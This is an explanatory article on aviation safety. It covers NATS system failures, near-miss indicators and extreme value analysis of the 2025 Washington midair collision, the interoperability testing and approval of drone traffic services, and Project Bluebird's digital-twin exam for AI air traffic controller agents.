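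NATS has had problems following up on recommendations before. The Register reported that when Swanwick failed in 2014, NATS had not acted on some recommendations from an outage in 2013. In 2016, NATS sent the CAA a progress report on its response to the 2014 failure, according to the CAA's *NATS system failure enquiry 2014*. Yet the CAA's investigation of the 2023 failure found little readily available evidence that NATS had consistently completed the actions from earlier reviews. In June 2026, the CAA's web page on the 2023 failure listed no document later than November 2024, so it did not show whether the processor can now set aside a flight plan it cannot handle.

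## The 2025 Washington collision: near misses as a safety measure

On 29 January 2025, a helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. In its press release *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, called it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. The UK's flight plan processor had run for five years without stopping before it failed in 2023, so its service record contained no warning. In Washington, the records already contained thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners before the collision.

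### The last two minutes

The airliner, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was arriving from Wichita with 64 people aboard. The helicopter was an Army Black Hawk with a crew of three, on an evaluation flight with night vision goggles. It was flying south along the Potomac on Route 4, a charted helicopter route where the maximum altitude in that area was 200 feet. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters on separate frequencies, so the two crews could not hear each other.

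About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, to make room for departures. The approach to runway 33 crosses Route 4. The table is based on the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet, 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor pilot reports it in sight and asks for visual separation. |
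| 26 | An automatic conflict alert starts on the controller's display. |
| 20 | The controller asks whether the crew can see the jet. The jet's TCAS issues a traffic alert. |
| 17 | The controller tells the crew to pass behind the jet, but a helicopter pilot presses a microphone switch and blocks the words. |
| 15 | The instructor again reports the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation. |
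| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 278 feet. |

Under visual separation, pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding the other aircraft. The instructor was probably watching the wrong lights, since five airplanes were approaching in the dark. The helicopter was also too high. Its altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, because several errors, each within its permitted tolerance, had added up.

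These events form a corner case in the wider sense, but the route left very little room for error. A helicopter at 200 feet over the river's east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33, and closer if it flew farther out over the water.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place the helicopter route there, its failure to review it and act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. It also cites the helicopter crew's failure to maintain effective visual separation, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors.

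### Why TCAS gave no instruction to climb

TCAS only advises pilots, and on descent it stops issuing resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground. The jet was at 448 feet when its crew heard "Traffic, traffic". The alert did not indicate where to look, and airline pilots were trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone. The crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

The designers set the altitude limit because aircraft waiting on the ground would otherwise have triggered advisories for arriving ones. Modern transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit.

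The NTSB simulated the collision with newer collision avoidance systems. ACAS Xa would have given the jet's crew a traffic alert about eight seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory, because it has the same altitude limits as the jet's existing system. When the simulation allowed advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. With the limits unchanged, equipping the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters still in development, cut the risk by more than half.

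These results come from a single set of circumstances. They do not show how many unnecessary climbs a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches, so the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate the change before requiring it.

### Lagging and leading indicators

A lagging indicator counts accidents. Airlines made 944,179 landings and take-offs at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 without colliding with a helicopter. By the rule of three, this shows only that the risk was probably below 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ per operation, so the record could not rule out a rate of about one collision a year at that level of traffic.

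A leading indicator counts events that may precede an accident, such as losses of separation, collision avoidance alerts and flights above a permitted altitude. These events are far more frequent than accidents, so a change in risk can show up sooner. The NTSB collected the following counts of encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. ASIAS is a programme through which the FAA and the industry share safety data.

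| Source | Period | Events | Per year | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | 2020–2024 | 85 | 18 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 26 | 2 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 | 0 | Army |
| TCAS traffic alerts | 2021–2024 | 5,328 | 1,332 | Airlines, ASIAS |
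| TCAS resolution advisories | 2021–2024 | 78 | 20 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 ft vertically | 2021–2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Radar: within 1,500 ft and 200 ft vertically | 2021–2024 | 85 | 26 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Radar: within 500 ft, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | 2018–2025 | 348 | 67 | FAA |

The two totals of 85 match by coincidence. The larger radar count of 15,214 includes the 85 closest encounters. These 15,214 encounters cannot all be counted as near-accidents, because the radar data do not show whether a helicopter crew could see the airplane and was passing it with the controller's approval.

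### What a useful indicator needs

An indicator needs a causal link to the accident it is meant to predict. Washington looked safer than average by its rate of TCAS resolution advisories, which was 13.9 per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationwide. It ranked 114th of 257 airports. But TCAS suppresses these advisories at low altitude, where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33, so their rate could hardly reflect the danger that caused the collision.

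Helicopter altitude was much more closely linked to the collision. In radar data from January 2024 to January 2025, 260 of the 523 flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the maximum altitude at least once. This count could have prompted questions about altimeters and the route before any two aircraft came close to each other.

The second requirement is a known exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the event to occur. The 15,214 encounters were 1.6% of airline operations at the airport. The 85 closest were 0.009%, or one operation in 11,000 (the NTSB's table gives 0.004%, which does not match its own counts). But many of those operations took place with no helicopter nearby, so a better denominator would be the number of landings on runway 33 while a helicopter was on Route 4.

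Only about 7% of aircraft landing towards the north used runway 33. If those landings produced 20% of the closest encounters, a landing on runway 33 would be about 3.3 times as likely to involve such an encounter as a landing on runway 1. An average for the whole airport would not show this difference.

Somebody must also decide in advance what value of the indicator requires action. The FAA's ARIA software scores encounters by their distance, predicted closest distance and closing speed, then sends the riskiest to human reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it flagged 874 encounters around Washington. The reviewers classified none as a near mid-air collision, even though the FAA defines the term more broadly than collision avoidance studies do. Its definition covers passes within 500 feet that create a possibility of collision, as well as any encounter that a pilot reports as a collision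 hazard. The NTSB found that the reviewers' judgements were subjective and focused mainly on compliance with regulations.

A fixed threshold would leave less to judgement. The closest encounters in the table averaged 2.2 a month. If they occurred independently at that rate, a month with seven or more would happen by chance about once in 12 years, so seven in a month could trigger an alarm. If the rate doubled, the alarm would take an average of about seven months to sound. But if the rate had been too high from the start, the alarm might never sound, so regulators also need an absolute limit derived from the collision risk they are willing to accept.

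Finally, an indicator has to resist under-reporting and gaming. Pilots filed about 18 reports a year, while radar found 67 encounters within 500 feet on only two helicopter routes. The Army's near-miss system contained no reports for the area. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say* cites employees who said managers discouraged some reports because they made the facility "look bad". If managers judge a facility by its number of reports, staff can improve its score by not filing them.

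Radar counts of close encounters are harder to suppress, but they depend on the distances chosen to define one. Jana Price, who chaired the NTSB's safety data group, noted in her board presentation that the first and later counts conflicted (Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. The NTSB recommended that it adopt an objective one and publish a database of the encounters and their locations.

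### From miss distances to collision probability

Setting an absolute limit requires estimating how many collisions to expect from a given number of close encounters. Extreme value theory can be used to extrapolate from observed extremes to unobserved ones. For many distributions, the amounts by which observations go beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution.

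Let u be a threshold distance and y the amount by which an encounter is closer than u. The probability that this amount exceeds y is

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ sets its shape. Distances cannot fall below zero. If the curve ends exactly there, σ = −ξu, and the formula reduces to

P(D < d | D < u) = (d/u)^k, with k = −1/ξ.

D is the closest distance between the two aircraft. A larger k means that very close passes are rarer compared with moderately close ones.

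The Washington data allow a rough illustration. Radar found 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet on Routes 1 and 4, of which 348 were within 500 feet. So 0.5^k = 348/4,067, which gives k ≈ 3.55. Suppose the aircraft collide if their centres come within 50 feet of each other. With 67 encounters a year within 500 feet, the expected number of collisions a year is

67 × (50/500)^3.55 ≈ 0.019,

or about one every 50 years.

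Spread over roughly 290,000 airline operations a year, this is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per landing or take-off. ICAO's overall target level of safety for high-altitude airspace is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or 10⁻⁸ for a two-hour flight. The two figures cover different risks, but a gap this large would have justified a closer look at the route.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, though. With k = 3, the interval between collisions falls to 15 years, and with k = 4 it rises to about 150. Counting passes within 70 feet as collisions, instead of passes within 50 feet, shortens the original estimate of 50 years to about 16. A proper analysis would fit the curve to every measured distance and test several thresholds. It would also allow for measurement error, since the Black Hawk's transponder reported height in steps of 100 feet.

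### When near misses and collisions have different causes

Extrapolation assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the observed near misses. If two aircraft passed each other at random, the probability of a miss distance below d would be proportional to the area of a circle with radius d, so k would be 2. The higher value at Washington suggests that something kept the aircraft apart, probably the route design and pilots who saw and avoided other aircraft. In the collision, the helicopter crew probably never saw the jet they were supposed to avoid.

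Suppose that in 1% of the encounters within 1,000 feet, neither crew has seen the other aircraft and they pass at random. That is about eight encounters a year. Two of the eight would be within 500 feet, which is hard to notice among 67. But the expected number of collisions among them is

8 × (50/1,000)² = 0.02 per year,

as many as in the original estimate. This small group could double the collision risk while barely changing the indicator. In the simulations of self-separating aircraft by Blom and Bakker, equipment failures similarly caused the collisions but not the smaller losses of spacing.

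The reverse error is also possible. If helicopter pilots kept farther from airplanes they could see, the number of close encounters would fall, but the danger from airplanes they had failed to identify would remain. Analysts can reduce both errors by sorting encounters by cause and extrapolating each group separately. This requires radio recordings and interviews as well as radar tracks, all collected soon after the event. The NTSB found that the FAA had no established process for telling operators that their aircraft had been in a near mid-air collision or had triggered a TCAS advisory. Helicopter operators were therefore largely unaware of these events, and one changed its procedures after learning of them.

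### The FAA's search for similar locations

In April 2025, the FAA published an analysis of US airports with charted helicopter routes. It combined radar tracks, TCAS events and near mid-air collision data to look for conflicts between the routes and airport traffic, and counted close encounters by measures such as distance and time to contact. The FAA identified hazards and proposed actions for the most urgent ones. The analysis left out Washington, which was to receive a separate review. As far as the NTSB knew, the FAA had not completed that review by January 2026.

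The FAA also used a machine learning model to sort pilots' and controllers' written reports from Washington into themes, including missed traffic advisories and evasive manoeuvres on approaches to runway 33. Such a model can help people find similar descriptions among hundreds of thousands of reports from other airports. But it cannot make up for missing reports, and it would have found nothing in the Army's near-miss records. The NTSB does not mention machine learning in its account of the April 2025 analysis, so it is unclear how much the technique helped to find similar locations.

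The FAA completed an audit of all US helicopter charts in November 2025 and planned to finish the required updates by 29 October 2026. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy was not satisfied with the FAA's evaluation of other risky places, according to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). In FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*, she acknowledges that the FAA was starting to evaluate its data, but says it still lacked a simple definition of a close call.

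The main operational change came in March 2026, when the FAA suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in busy airspace around major airports. Controllers there must now use radar to keep them specific distances apart. The FAA said its data analysis had shown that visual separation was not enough in heavy traffic (NPR's *FAA tightens safety rules for helicopters and planes around major airports* (2026)). The rule covers more than 150 airports, according to Associated Press' *FAA mandates radar separation for helicopters and planes* (2026). The FAA also cited two new near misses, at San Antonio on 27 February and at Burbank on 2 March.

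*A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) reported in August that aircraft were still coming too close together. In November, a National Academies committee found that the FAA did not always use its safety data to spot new hazards or to check whether its corrections worked (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*). To check whether the March rule worked, the FAA would have to compare the rate of close encounters before and after it, using the same definition of a close encounter and allowing for changes in traffic.

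### Whether the warning was clear only in hindsight

After an accident, investigators know which airport, runway and type of encounter to search for. Before the Washington collision, the warnings were mixed in with many other records. Of the 172,518 mandatory reports controllers filed related to Washington's airspace between 2013 and 2024, only 90 described close calls between helicopters and airplanes. PSA Airlines and the pilots' and controllers' unions took part in safety reviews but had not identified a heightened collision risk. PSA had no access to the radar counts, so the objection that the risk was clear only in hindsight is fairly convincing in its case.

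A fair test would rank Washington against every other airport, using one definition of a close encounter and only data from before the collision. If 50 airports had higher rates, Washington's count alone would have been a weak warning. The FAA's national analysis could have provided this comparison if it had included Washington.

The objection is much weaker for the FAA, which held the radar data, the ARIA scores and the controllers' reports. Its officials acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the indicators. Within about three months of the collision, the FAA had analyzed other airports, largely using data systems it already had.

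On 24 May 2013, a regional jet aborted its landing and narrowly avoided a helicopter at this exact location, after a controller had told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, according to The Air Current. A working group of tower controllers then proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The FAA did not adopt the proposal, and it later refused to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart because it used that term for movements on the ground. In Aven's terms, the controllers knew of the danger and their managers disregarded it.

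The FAA also required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had carried them out at Washington. A reviewer could have calculated the 75-foot gap from the helicopter chart and the angle of the approach to runway 33, without encounter statistics or extreme value theory.

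## Automated drone traffic services: testing many systems together

In Washington, a controller and two crews had to keep the aircraft apart in real time. Delivery drones near Dallas fly without a controller. Their operators' software compares planned routes before take-off and rejects any plan that overlaps an earlier one.

In 2024, the FAA authorised companies to share airspace there in this way, with drones flying beyond their pilots' sight. The FAA says that industry manages the airspace under the agency's oversight, and that all flights stay below 400 feet and away from crewed aircraft. According to the delivery company Flytrex, 17 service providers and operators were taking part by January 2026. DroneLife describes Flytrex's flights alongside those of its competitor Wing. Each company can build its own software, so a test of one product shows only part of how the network will behave.

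### How two operators avoid the same airspace

The providers follow F3548, published by the standards organisation ASTM as *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). Under this standard, an operator describes a flight as one or more volumes of airspace, each with an earliest entry time and a latest exit time. Two plans conflict if a volume in one shares at least one point with a volume in the other and the times of those volumes overlap. A shared directory stores the approximate location of every plan and the contact details of the provider that manages it.

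Suppose operator A plans a delivery for 10:00, and operator B then wants to cross the same street at the same time.

1. A's provider finds no conflict and registers the plan as "Accepted".
2. B's provider searches the directory, learns that A has a plan nearby and requests the details from A's provider.
3. It finds an overlap. If the regulator does not allow conflicts between flights of equal priority, the first plan keeps its airspace, so B needs another route or time. The standard leaves the solution to B's provider.
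4. B's provider submits a new plan with the version numbers of the nearby plans it has checked. If one is missing or out of date, the directory rejects the submission and the provider has to check again.

If wind pushes A's drone out of its planned volume, A's provider changes the flight's state to "Nonconforming" and adds a volume covering where the drone may go, even if this overlaps B's plan. B's provider receives a notification and can ask for the drone's position, but B has to decide what to do. If A's drone returns to its plan, the extra volume is removed. If it stays outside for too long, the flight becomes "Contingent", after which it can only end, and A's provider replaces the whole plan with the area the drone might reach.

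The standard does not cover avoidance manoeuvres in flight. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) points out that current concepts do not define the radio channel or messages drones would need to coordinate directly with each other. If B's replanning fails, the remaining protection is onboard collision avoidance equipment.

A provider can also lose its connection. If this happens before A's drone takes off, the other providers give A's plan the lowest priority, so B may plan through it. This is safe as long as A cannot activate the flight while its provider is down. If A's drone is already in the air, the directory still shows that a plan exists, but B's provider can no longer find out from A's provider whether the drone is following the plan.

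### The same scenarios for every provider

When NASA began flight tests of drone traffic services, it struggled to get a dozen independently built services working at a comparable quality, so it developed automated checks. InterUSS, an open-source organisation, now maintains a test suite that runs the same scenarios against every provider. In *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived*, published by the air traffic industry body CANSO, InterUSS reported that several participants in Dallas had completed a phase of this testing.

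The suite gives instructions to the provider under test and to a simulated second provider. For instance:

- The second provider's flight occupies an area, and the tested provider tries to plan, activate or move a flight into it. It should refuse each time.
- The second provider shares invalid data about its flight. The tested provider should refuse to plan a flight nearby.
- The suite tries to register a plan without the version number of an overlapping one. The directory should reject it.

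An InterUSS report for the US configuration sorts the results by requirement. One requirement, on searching the directory, has checks in 18 scenarios. The suite ran none of those checks in the two scenarios where a provider has gone down, or in the scenario where a higher-priority flight needs the airspace.

Most of the planning scenarios involve two flights, although the 17 participants near Dallas could form 136 pairs and 680 groups of three. Testing each provider against the same simulated partner avoids testing every pair. But two providers could both pass and still interpret an unusual message differently.

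### What approval permits

A provider submits its test report to the FAA as part of its application for approval. The FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024) lists 21 criteria for any drone service and another 28 for providers that compare flight plans. The criteria include a hazard analysis, a controlled process for software updates, and retention of service data for at least 45 days. A declaration or service agreement is enough evidence for many criteria. The FAA requires the test report but does not expect detailed results.

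The guidance treats some failures as not applicable. According to the guidance, US providers will not be marked as down in the directory, so InterUSS did not run those scenarios. The guidance also sets aside the rule for changing a flight's state to "Nonconforming", because the providers do not offer the monitoring service that would make the change. In the example above, B might therefore receive no warning when A's drone drifts out of its volume. These simplifications make approval easier but remove the parts of the standard that matter most when something goes wrong.

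An approved service can help an operator show that it has reduced the risk of collisions between drones. The FAA limited the evaluation to uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet above the ground. ASTM states that its safety analysis is not a full safety case for any operator, so the delivery company DroneUp claimed too much when it called its letter of acceptance "proof that UTM is ready to redefine how airspace is shared". The tests show that a provider exchanges and compares plans correctly in the chosen scenarios, but they do not measure a collision rate.

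### Why time inside the planned volume says little about collisions

Comparing plans is useful only if drones follow them. ASTM therefore requires drones to spend at least a specified percentage of their flight time inside their planned volumes and to leave them only rarely. Providers check this over many flights, because an operator whose drones often fail to meet these requirements may be planning volumes that are too small.

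Suppose the required percentage is 95%. The table compares two invented operators who both meet it.

| | Operator C | Operator D |
|---|---|---|
| Exits per flight hour | 60 | 1 |
| Length of each exit | 3 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Time inside the volume | 95% | 95% |
| Distance outside | 2 metres | Up to 300 metres |
| Exits that reach another drone's occupied volume | None | 1 in 20 |
| Probability of a collision after such an exit | – | 1 in 1,000 |
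| Collisions per flight hour | About 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The percentage is the same, but only D poses a real danger. A limit on the number of exits would not help, because C would exceed it first. Collision risk depends on how far drones stray and on who is flying there at the time.

Averages also hide common-mode failures, which affect many drones at once. Suppose 20 drones always fly at the same time, for 50 hours each. They stay inside their volumes except for ten minutes, when someone jams satellite navigation across the city and all 20 drift out. Conformance over the 1,000 flight hours is still 99.7%. It would also be 99.7% if each drone had spent ten minutes outside at a random time, but any given pair would then have been outside together for about 1/90,000 of the time, compared with 1/300 in the jamming case.

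Mathematical proofs about these services have the same weakness. *SkyTrakx* (2020), a toolkit for simulating and verifying drone traffic protocols, guarantees safety only if the drones stay in their declared volumes.

NASA's *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations* proposes a more direct measure. It calculates the collision risk between any two planned volumes, then tests whether a conflict detection service can reduce that risk to the target level of safety. This is closer to the approach regulators took with reduced vertical separation, although a calculation for two volumes does not by itself cover a citywide failure. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) still listed two basic questions as unanswered: whether comparing plans alone can achieve the target level of safety, and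 when providers also need to monitor conformance.

### How much depends on participation

ASTM estimates that comparing plans before take-off makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely. It names participation and the rate of abnormal events as the key variables. Evans, Egorov and colleagues (2023), from Airbus and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, varied participation and conformance in Monte Carlo simulations. *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation*, a summary by Acubed, the Airbus innovation centre involved in the study, reports 99% fewer mid-air collisions, even in denser traffic, as long as participation stayed high and conformance met the standard.

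A simple calculation shows how high participation has to be. Suppose a fraction f of the drones take part, participants and non-participants mix evenly, and comparing plans makes collisions between participants 1,000 times less likely. Only f² of the pairs consist of two participants, so the share of collisions that remains is

1 − 0.999f².

| Participation | Collisions remaining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
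| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000-fold |
| 99% | 2.1% | 48-fold |
| 95% | 9.8% | 10-fold |
| 90% | 19% | 5-fold |

Participation would have to exceed 99.5% to prevent 99% of collisions. It could be somewhat lower if participants also detected and avoided other drones in flight. Better planning software would make little difference at 90% participation, because nearly all the remaining collisions would involve a drone outside the system.

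### Many drones replanning at once

Even with full participation, the network can slow down when operators urgently need new flight plans. In *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, Jessen (2025) simulated such a case at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with two providers and one directory. In the scenario, the authorities suddenly close some airspace, for example for a VIP visit, and 40 planned flights need new plans. Meanwhile, a drone already in the air leaves its planned volume. Its operator has 60 seconds to get a new plan accepted before declaring a contingency, which may mean ending the flight early.

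The delay comes from the version numbers. While one provider checks a plan, another may register a flight nearby. The first provider then has out-of-date information and has to start again. In Jessen's simulation, a provider could try five times.

Suppose a check takes two seconds and other providers change nearby plans at random, once every four seconds on average. The chance of finishing a check without interruption is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. If the changes come once a second on average, the chance falls to e^(−2), or about 14%, and all five attempts fail almost half the time.

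When providers received the 40 plans within 30 seconds, the slowest 5% of checks took nearly 30 seconds or longer. That is half of the time available to the drone in the air, before counting the time to calculate a route, get the operator's approval and send the route to the drone. The paper's summary also reports a level of demand at which replanning in flight could not finish in time.

These times come from one scenario, with prototype software running on a single computer, and Jessen left validation to future work, so they are weak evidence about the delay in a real city. The mechanism is more convincing because it follows from how the directory accepts plans. Jessen suggests giving urgent plans priority or making providers take turns.

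The simulation also showed that a fast connection is an advantage. One provider's flight was always rejected under normal conditions, but its chances improved as Jessen slowed the other provider's connection. The two flights did not conflict directly but were linked through conflicts with other flights. ASTM's standard sets no requirements for fair access.

A loss of satellite navigation, which Jessen did not simulate, could trigger the same surge. Dozens of drones might leave their volumes within seconds. If providers monitor conformance, each would add a large volume around its lost drones. These volumes would overlap other plans and force more operators to replan. The directory would then be slowest when the drones' positions were least certain. A test of this cascade would need many simulated drones, several real providers and a shared navigation failure. InterUSS has a load test for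 the directory, which covers one part of the cascade.

A faulty update could be harder to notice, because nothing would slow down. The directory runs as several synchronised copies, so that providers can switch if one fails. If an update to all the copies made searches omit flights near the edge of a map square, even providers whose own software worked correctly would see that airspace as free and accept overlapping plans. Extra copies do not help if they run the same faulty software, as with the UK's flight plan processor and its backup. Operators of the directory could limit the damage by running the full test suite before each update, then updating one copy first and comparing its answers with those of the others.

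ResilienX's *Security and Performance Monitoring for UTM Ecosystems* describes a twelve-month project for the FAA that identified performance indicators and failure modes for a typical network and tested some of them.

### Rules for the United States and Europe

The Dallas flights rely on individual FAA approvals. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, for drones flying beyond their pilots' sight and for the services that support them. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 and that the legal deadline for the rule is 7 December. A Department of Transportation official told the industry in July that the final rule would closely resemble the proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

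The most disputed part of the proposal concerns crewed aircraft, which the ASTM standard covers only if somebody reserves airspace for them. Pilots who do not broadcast their position would generally have to give way to drones. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists exceptions for busy controlled airspace, the most densely populated areas, and aircraft taking off or landing at airports and heliports. More than half of the original comments addressed right of way, and the FAA reopened the consultation until 11 February 2026, as AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports. The rule would rely on the kind of visual avoidance that failed in Washington, and a pilot may find it very hard to see a small drone in time to give way.

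Some drones will remain outside any such system. In January 2025, a private drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, a collision that delivery companies could not have prevented by exchanging plans with each other. The drone's operator admitted in a plea agreement that he had lost sight of it.

The rules for U-space, Europe's version of drone traffic management, have applied since January 2023, but only in airspace that a member state designates for it. Drone operators there need a flight authorisation from a certified provider before take-off, and providers handle requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. Like the American system, U-space therefore depends on participation and on accurate, up-to-date plans.

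## Project Bluebird: examining AI controllers in a simulated airspace

Delivery drones near Dallas avoid each other mainly by comparing plans before take-off. Airliners need instructions throughout a flight, and a human controller still decides each one. In a research programme called Project Bluebird, NATS, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and the University of Exeter are building AI agents that could make these decisions. NATS said early on that the project would produce the first AI system able to control part of the airspace in live trials. On its current project page, NATS describes agents that would help controllers and potentially advise them.

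The team tests the agents in a digital twin of the airspace, using an exam adapted from the course for trainee controllers. The agents act alone during the tests, but only simulated aircraft follow their instructions.

### How the simulated airspace works

A digital twin is a simulation of a real system, built from that system's data and checked against it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the high-altitude airspace controlled from London Area Control Centre at Swanwick. The twin uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, controllers' instructions and weather.

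A tester chooses one or more of the 32 sectors for an agent to control, and the twin replays recorded traffic everywhere else. When an aircraft enters a chosen sector, the twin stops following the recording and calculates how the aircraft would respond to the agent's instructions. The twin can also generate artificial traffic with a chosen density, weather and pattern of conflicts.

The agent cannot know exactly how an aircraft will respond. It sees a wind forecast, while the twin moves the aircraft with a "true" wind that the agent does not see. Simulated pilots can react late or misunderstand an instruction. Climbs and descents also vary, although they always obey an energy balance. At constant true airspeed, this is

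rate of climb = (T − D) × V / (m × g)

where T is thrust, D is drag, V is airspeed, m is mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A negative result is a descent. EUROCONTROL's standard performance model, BADA, uses one set of values for each aircraft type. The twin keeps the equation but adds variation. For descents, it varies the speed and the drag, which at height h is

D(h) = average drag at h + Σ αᵢφᵢ(h)

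Each φᵢ is a typical pattern of deviation from the average, which the team extracted from recorded flights. For each aircraft, the twin draws the weights αᵢ at random from a distribution fitted to that aircraft type.

Suppose a 60-tonne aircraft flies at 200 metres per second as it descends, with 30,000 newtons more drag than thrust. It loses about 2,000 feet per minute. With another 3,000 newtons of drag, it would lose about 2,200. After five minutes, the two descents would differ by 1,000 feet, which is the vertical separation minimum. An agent trained only with average aircraft might rely on gaps that would not exist in real traffic.

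### The case for the twin's accuracy

An agent's results in the twin mean little if the simulated aircraft behave unrealistically. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, address this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a main claim to the evidence for it. Their main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. Eleven narrower claims support it:

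| Part of the twin | Claims | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 | The records are relevant, complete and correct |
| Virtual airspace | 3 | It represents and replays traffic accurately, and generates realistic scenarios |
| Trajectory prediction | 3 | It matches the training college's simulator, the average real flight and the variation between flights |
| Link to the agents | 3 | Messages arrive intact, the metrics measure performance and the agents can explain their plans |

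Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin has passed. Most of the published figures concern trajectory prediction.

In one test, the team took the instructions that human trainees had given in the college's simulator, entered them in the twin and compared the aircraft's positions in the two systems. Instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, because smaller errors were unlikely to change the conflicts in an exercise. In the three exam exercises, the average errors were 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically. In the worst of the three, about 8% of the aircraft exceeded a limit, and the team checked these by hand.

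This test compares one simulator with another, and real flights are harder to predict. For Boeing 737-800s descending during a week in July 2019, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute with the twin and 1,009 with BADA. At 566 feet per minute, the altitude error would still exceed the vertical separation minimum after two minutes. The training data came from July to September 2019, which includes the test week, so some of the improvement may come from testing the model on flights it was trained on.

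The team also checked whether simulated descents vary as much as real ones. For the time a Boeing 737-800 takes to reach the bottom of its descent, it reports two measures:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.158. If one counts the share of descents that finish within a given time, the real and simulated shares differ by at most 15.8 percentage points.
- The Wasserstein distance is 31.8 seconds. This is the average amount by which one would have to shift the simulated times to match the real ones.

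Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for either measure, and neither is good at detecting missing rare events. Suppose one real flight in 1,000 takes ten minutes longer to descend than normal, and the twin never produces such a flight. This omission changes the first measure by at most 0.001 and the second by 0.6 seconds, so a twin could match ordinary traffic closely and still contain no corner cases.

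### What the twin leaves out

The team deliberately leaves emergency, military and police flights out of its data, and it trains the descent model only on descents of at least 500 feet per minute. The twin does not yet support holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as one to fly at exactly that speed. Testers have to set up radio failures, cabin decompressions and intruding aircraft by hand, although the team plans to automate this.

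The team also uses language models to write scenarios, rather than to control traffic. In benchmarks with 2 to 30 aircraft, GPT-5 had to produce the requested number of aircraft, routes and crossings without causing a conflict. It succeeded every time after a program reported its errors. The benchmarks show that GPT-5 can follow a request, but a tester still has to think of the event to request. They don't show that the resulting traffic is realistic, which is a separate claim in the assurance case.

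### A trainee controller's exam for machines

The exam is part of a framework called Machine Basic Training, which *Human-in-the-Loop Testing* describes in detail. NATS's trainee controllers take a five-month basic course based on UK regulations, with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The team rebuilt these exercises in the twin so agents could practise on them, and kept the exam exercises hidden.

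In the exam, an agent controls traffic in three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watches. The instructor grades each skill as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and explains the grades in a written report. A certified assessor then reads the reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in every skill to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and a small, isolated error is unlikely to fail an agent, but a repeated one may.

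To check whether instructors grade consistently, the team asked at least seven of them to assess each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. That agreement is far better than chance but leaves considerable doubt about any one instructor's grade. The instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees.

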